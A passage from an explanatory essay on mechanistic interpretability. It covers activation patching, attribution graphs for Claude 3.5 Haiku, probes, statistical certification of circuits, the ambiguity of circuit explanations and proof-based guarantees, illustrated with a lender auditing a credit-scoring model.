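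Patching keeps the weights fixed, so it measures a kind of reliance, but on an internal component instead of an input. It also has some of the same problems. The result depends on the replacement, which could be zero, an average or the activation from a particular prompt. If two heads carry the same information, corrupting one may change little because the other makes up for it. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues suspected this in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (2025). When they kept the other heads from adjusting, they could change the model's answer by altering fewer than half as many heads.

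### Attribution graphs

Patching shows that a head matters but not what information it carries. Individual neurons are hard to interpret because many respond to several unrelated concepts. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) therefore replaces the MLPs with components that are easier to interpret.

1. Train a second network, a *cross-layer transcoder*, to imitate the MLPs' outputs. A penalty keeps most of its units, called *features*, at zero for any given token. The largest version for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active per token.
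2. Substitute these features for the MLPs. The result is the *replacement model*.
3. For one prompt, fix the attention patterns, which determine how much each head reads from each position, at their values in the original model. Fix the factors that rescale activations too. Add error terms to make up for whatever the transcoder gets wrong.
4. Draw an edge between two features, equal to the first feature's activation times the weight that connects it to the second. Because of step 3 these effects are linear, so the edges into a feature add up to its total input.
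5. Delete the nodes and edges that contribute least to the output.
6. Change features in the original model and check whether the effects match the graph.

For the sum 36 + 59, the graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku had separate paths for the approximate size of the answer and for its last digit. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98 instead of 95. The last digit changed while the approximate size stayed the same, as expected from the graph. An importance measure could show that both numbers matter, but not that the model handles size and last digit separately.

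The outputs match exactly after step 3 only because of the error terms. Without these terms, the best replacement for a smaller, 18-layer model chose the same next token as that model in about 50% of test cases. The test left out prompts that the model got wrong or answered with more than 80% confidence. In one representative graph, features accounted for 80% of the most important inputs to nodes, and error terms for the rest. For an obfuscated request to write malware, nearly all the nodes on the disguised words were error terms, so the graph couldn't show what led the model to refuse.

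The replacement model may also reach the same output through different computations. The graphs' measure of one feature's influence on another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of removing the first feature from the original model. When Ameisen and colleagues made the same changes in both models, the effects were similar one layer later but diverged over further layers.

A graph that holds attention patterns fixed doesn't show why the model reads from one position rather than another. Claude 3.5 Haiku was asked which year World War II ended, with 1945 as option B, and it chose B. The graph traced this answer to the letter B in the prompt, but not to anything that identified 1945 as correct. Kamath and colleagues address this by splitting each attention score into contributions from pairs of features, one at the position that reads and one at the position it reads from. They found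 features for correct answers, and could move the model's choice to A or C by suppressing these features on B and adding them to another option. Their method doesn't automatically identify what kept an attention head from reading elsewhere.

Circuit-tracing tools have spread beyond Anthropic, which released them in *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) and cautioned that the graphs they produce only partially reveal a model's steps. A later method, presented in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, traces the causes of attention in a single run, without a replacement model or patching.

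### Two networks with the same outputs

Suppose a lender scores each applicant by the larger of two risks, d estimated from debts and p estimated from postcode. Two networks could calculate this in different ways:

- The debt-first network computes d + max(0, p − d).
- The postcode-first network computes p + max(0, d − p).

Both networks output the larger of d and p for every possible pair of numbers. Postcode's intrinsic importance is the same whichever network the lender uses, because it depends only on the population. Reliance is also the same, since any change to an input changes both outputs equally. Shuffling can't distinguish the networks either, because their outputs match even on unrealistic inputs. It did distinguish the earlier models that each copied one of two identical inputs, since those gave different outputs on unrealistic inputs.

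An internal change does distinguish them. For example, we can set the hidden unit, which computes the maximum, to zero for an applicant with d = 0.04 and p = 0.10.

| Network | Hidden unit | Normal output | Output with the unit at zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debt-first | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| Postcode-first | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

*Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) turns this into a general limit on certification. It defines D* as the average information per trial that separates the true mechanism from the nearest one that would make a claim false, using the best mix of the available experiments. If D* is zero, no test with a false alarm rate of α can confirm the claim with probability above α, however many trials it uses. Otherwise, a test that is sure to eventually confirm a true claim needs at least log(1/α)/D* trials on average.

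One of their examples compares a network that contains loops with a simple chain. Both have the same relationship between input and output after two time steps, so no number of input–output trials at that delay can tell them apart. Recording one internal unit distinguishes them with odds of 20 to 1 in about 17 trials. Input–output tests at other delays might also distinguish them, because the relationships match only at two steps.

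### Information a network carries but does not use

Researchers often look for information inside a network with a *probe*, a simple model trained to predict something, such as an applicant's postcode, from the activations. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the network uses it. Suppose a hidden unit copies the postcode, but every connection out of it has a weight of zero. The probe would be right every time, yet changing the unit would never affect the score. If the network uses postcode nowhere else, its reliance on postcode is zero.

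Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) found something similar in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They studied transformers trained to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The models add a learned vector for each number's position to their activations, so a probe should be able to recover the position from them, but the order of the numbers doesn't affect the answer. When Gross and colleagues removed the effect of position on attention, the average accuracy of 151 models barely changed, from 99.92% to 99.93%. The position information that the attention heads copied was also unimportant to performance.

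A lender therefore can't use a probe alone to certify that its model relies on postcode. The lender has to follow the probe with an intervention, such as patching.

### Error rates for circuits

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, apply statistical tests to six circuits from earlier research. Two came from transformers that researchers had constructed to run a known program, and the other four from trained transformers. Three of the tests set a strict standard:

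- **Equivalence:** the circuit and the full model each do better than the other on about half of the prompts, to within 0.1.
- **Independence:** once the circuit is removed, the rest of the network's score is unrelated to the full model's score.
- **Minimality:** the circuit has no connection that matters as little as a randomly added one.

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
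| Two constructed circuits | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Repeating an earlier sequence | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Completing Python documentation | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Mary and John | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Giving a later year than the one in the prompt | Fail | Fail | Fail |

A circuit passes these tests when they find no significant fault, so a pass may only mean that the sample was too small. Shi and colleagues didn't study how often the equivalence and independence tests miss a real fault. To certify equivalence, a test would have to reject the assumption that the circuit and the model differ by more than 0.1. If each did better on exactly half of the prompts, about 70 prompts would suffice to reject it at the 5% level. Even then, the circuit's scores could be far from the model's if they were too high as often as too low.

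Their sufficiency test does start from the sceptical assumption. It compares the circuit with 100 random ones. If the circuit beats at least 96 of them, the test certifies that it is closer to the full model than at least 90% of random circuits. The last two circuits in the table failed all three strict tests, but did significantly better than random circuits with 90% of the model's connections. They also contained unnecessary parts. For example, Shi and colleagues could remove about half the connections from the later-year circuit without making it less faithful to the model.

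A patching effect is an average over prompts, so it can also have an ordinary confidence interval. But that interval is invalid if researchers watch the results arrive and stop when they look good, as they often do. Asiaee uses *confidence sequences*, which contain the true value at every sample size simultaneously with, say, 95% probability. For a 13-head circuit in GPT-2, 102 prompts were enough to certify an average recovery of at least 0.90, and 357 were enough to certify 0.95.

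The certificate applies only to the stated prompts and patches. In another of Asiaee's experiments, a compressed network for recognising digits agreed with the original about 99% of the time when each internal value had a 10% chance of being swapped with one from another image. When the chance of a swap was 50%, they agreed only 69% of the time.

He and colleagues certify claims that a small set of attention heads is enough to carry an answer. They transfer the heads' activations from one prompt to another and count how often the model switches to the first prompt's answer. In seven language models with up to 7.6 billion parameters, they certified 220 of 223 such claims, using between 32 and about 45,000 interventions per claim. A computer search proposed each set of heads. To avoid a winner's curse, they count only evidence from prompts drawn after the search proposed the set.

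The usual practice of estimating the success rate and comparing it with a threshold is less reliable than the procedure of He et al. With 100 prompts on GPT-2 models, the usual practice accepted claims that were false by half a percentage point 38% of the time. The procedure of He et al. accepted none in 3,600 trials.

Showing that no smaller set would work is harder, because the test must rule out every smaller set. Ruling out all pairs of heads took 100,000 to 300,000 interventions per model. He and colleagues could therefore certify the exact size of the smallest set in some cases. Three related models recalled countries' capitals with at least 99.9% accuracy, but one needed exactly two heads and the others exactly three.

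### Many circuits for one network

We can know that a set of three heads is enough without knowing how many other sets would also be enough. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) counted the possible explanations of very small networks. One network had two hidden layers of three units each and computed XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. Eighty-five parts of this network each reproduced its behaviour perfectly when run alone. These parts had an average of about 536 consistent interpretations each as a sequence of logical operations, for a total of more than 45,000 explanations.

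This is partly because their test of a circuit compares only outputs. A part of the network can reproduce the right answers even if the full network computes them differently. But 159 explanations still passed a stricter test, which changed internal values and checked whether a proposed algorithm responded in the same way, even though they tried only two algorithms.

As the network's hidden layers widened from two units to five, the median number of circuit-based explanations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number, so the richer tasks of a language model may rule out more explanations than XOR does. More data can't resolve the ambiguity if all the explanations pass the test on every input. That may not matter to someone who only wants to predict or control the model, but an auditor who asks whether it uses a lookup table or a house-price estimate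 needs to know which explanation is right.

Circuits also vary with the prompts researchers happen to use. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, drew 100 resampled datasets for each of three tasks and searched for a circuit in each dataset. On average, the connections that two circuits shared made up 56% of the connections found in at least one of them. At that rate, two circuits with 20 connections each would share about 14.

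For exact patching, the standard deviation of a connection's effect across prompts was often about half the mean. Averaging over 100 prompts would reduce the standard error to 5% of the mean, so this variation isn't alarming by itself. The faster approximations used on large networks varied more, with standard deviations often above the mean. Choosing a circuit then magnifies small differences, because a slight change in the estimated effect of a connection near the cut-off can add it to the circuit or remove it.

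Circuits were more stable across fresh datasets than across resampled ones, with an overlap of 79%. This is odd, because fresh prompts also introduce sampling error, so the 56% figure may overstate the problem. The circuits also depended heavily on the choice of method. For the later-year task in one Llama model, two settings gave circuits with 28 and 10 connections, only three of which were shared.

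Méloux and colleagues recommend reporting how much a circuit changes under resampling, and tentatively suggest an average overlap of 80% as the minimum for calling it stable. *Certified Circuits* (2026) goes further by running the search on many randomly thinned datasets to find circuits that are guaranteed to be stable under limited edits to the data. A stable circuit could still be the wrong explanation if the search makes the same mistake every time.

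### Proofs based on an explanation

An explanation of a network can also shorten a mathematical proof about its performance. Gross and colleagues did this for their models that find the largest of four numbers. Checking all 16.8 million possible sequences gives the exact accuracy but takes about 2^47 arithmetic operations.

The explanation is that the attention head gives much more weight to larger numbers and copies the number it attends to. Gross and colleagues proved that such a model gets a sequence right if it gets certain simpler sequences right, each with at most three different numbers. Checking only these simpler sequences took about 2^25 operations, roughly four million times fewer than checking every sequence, and proved that the model's average accuracy is at least 95.3%. Another proof used more of the explanation and took 2^21 operations, but it guaranteed an average accuracy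 of only 70.2%.

The guarantee weakens because the proof must cover the worst case for anything the explanation leaves out. Small errors in different parts of a network may cancel in practice, but unless someone can explain why, the proof must also cover the case where they add up. Gross and colleagues expect this to be a major obstacle for larger networks.

Held-out records would be enough if the lender only wanted to estimate a model's accuracy. The proof is more useful for judging the explanation, as *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) proposes, because a more faithful explanation allows a tighter guarantee. Other proofs are about circuits directly. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses software verification to prove properties of circuits over continuous ranges of inputs and patches, but *Certified Circuits* notes that exact verifiers of this kind work only on small models and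 datasets.

### Testing internal features as inputs

The theory of intrinsic importance could apply to features inside a network as well as to inputs such as income and postcode. The result would depend on the outcome the analyst chose.

If the outcome is whether applicants repay, the analyst compares the best predictions from all of a layer's features with the best predictions without one of them. Like a probe, this measures what information the feature adds. A feature the network never uses could still have high importance.

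If the outcome is the network's own score, the analysis measures how much the score varies with a feature when the rest of the layer stays the same, so an unused feature has zero importance. This version can also distinguish the two networks that output the larger of d and p. Suppose d is equally likely to be 0.04 or 0.10, and p is independently equally likely to be 0.04 or 0.06. The hidden unit's unscaled importance is 0.00005 in the debt-first network, where it represents what postcode adds to debts, and 0.00065 in the postcode-first network, where it represents what debts add to postcode.

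Overlap between features would be a serious problem in a large network. With millions of features, any one of them may be almost determined by the others, so each could have an importance near zero, as duplicate inputs do. Replacing a feature's value with one from a random prompt can also create combinations that never occur, as shuffling an input can. These combinations may activate pathways that are dormant in normal use, a problem that Méloux and colleagues mention for other interventions.

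*High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026) suggests two further uses of statistics: a measure of the variance a circuit explains, similar to R-squared, and corrections for testing thousands of neurons at once. He et al. point out that their certificates would work unchanged for features, because the certificates need only a record of successes and failures.

An error rate for a feature's effect wouldn't cover mistakes in how researchers label the feature. Even in simple addition, Ameisen and colleagues at first thought a feature represented sums that end in 5, when it represented adding numbers that end in 6 and 9. A lender could certify that a feature labelled "postcode" changes its model's scores and still be wrong about what the feature represents.
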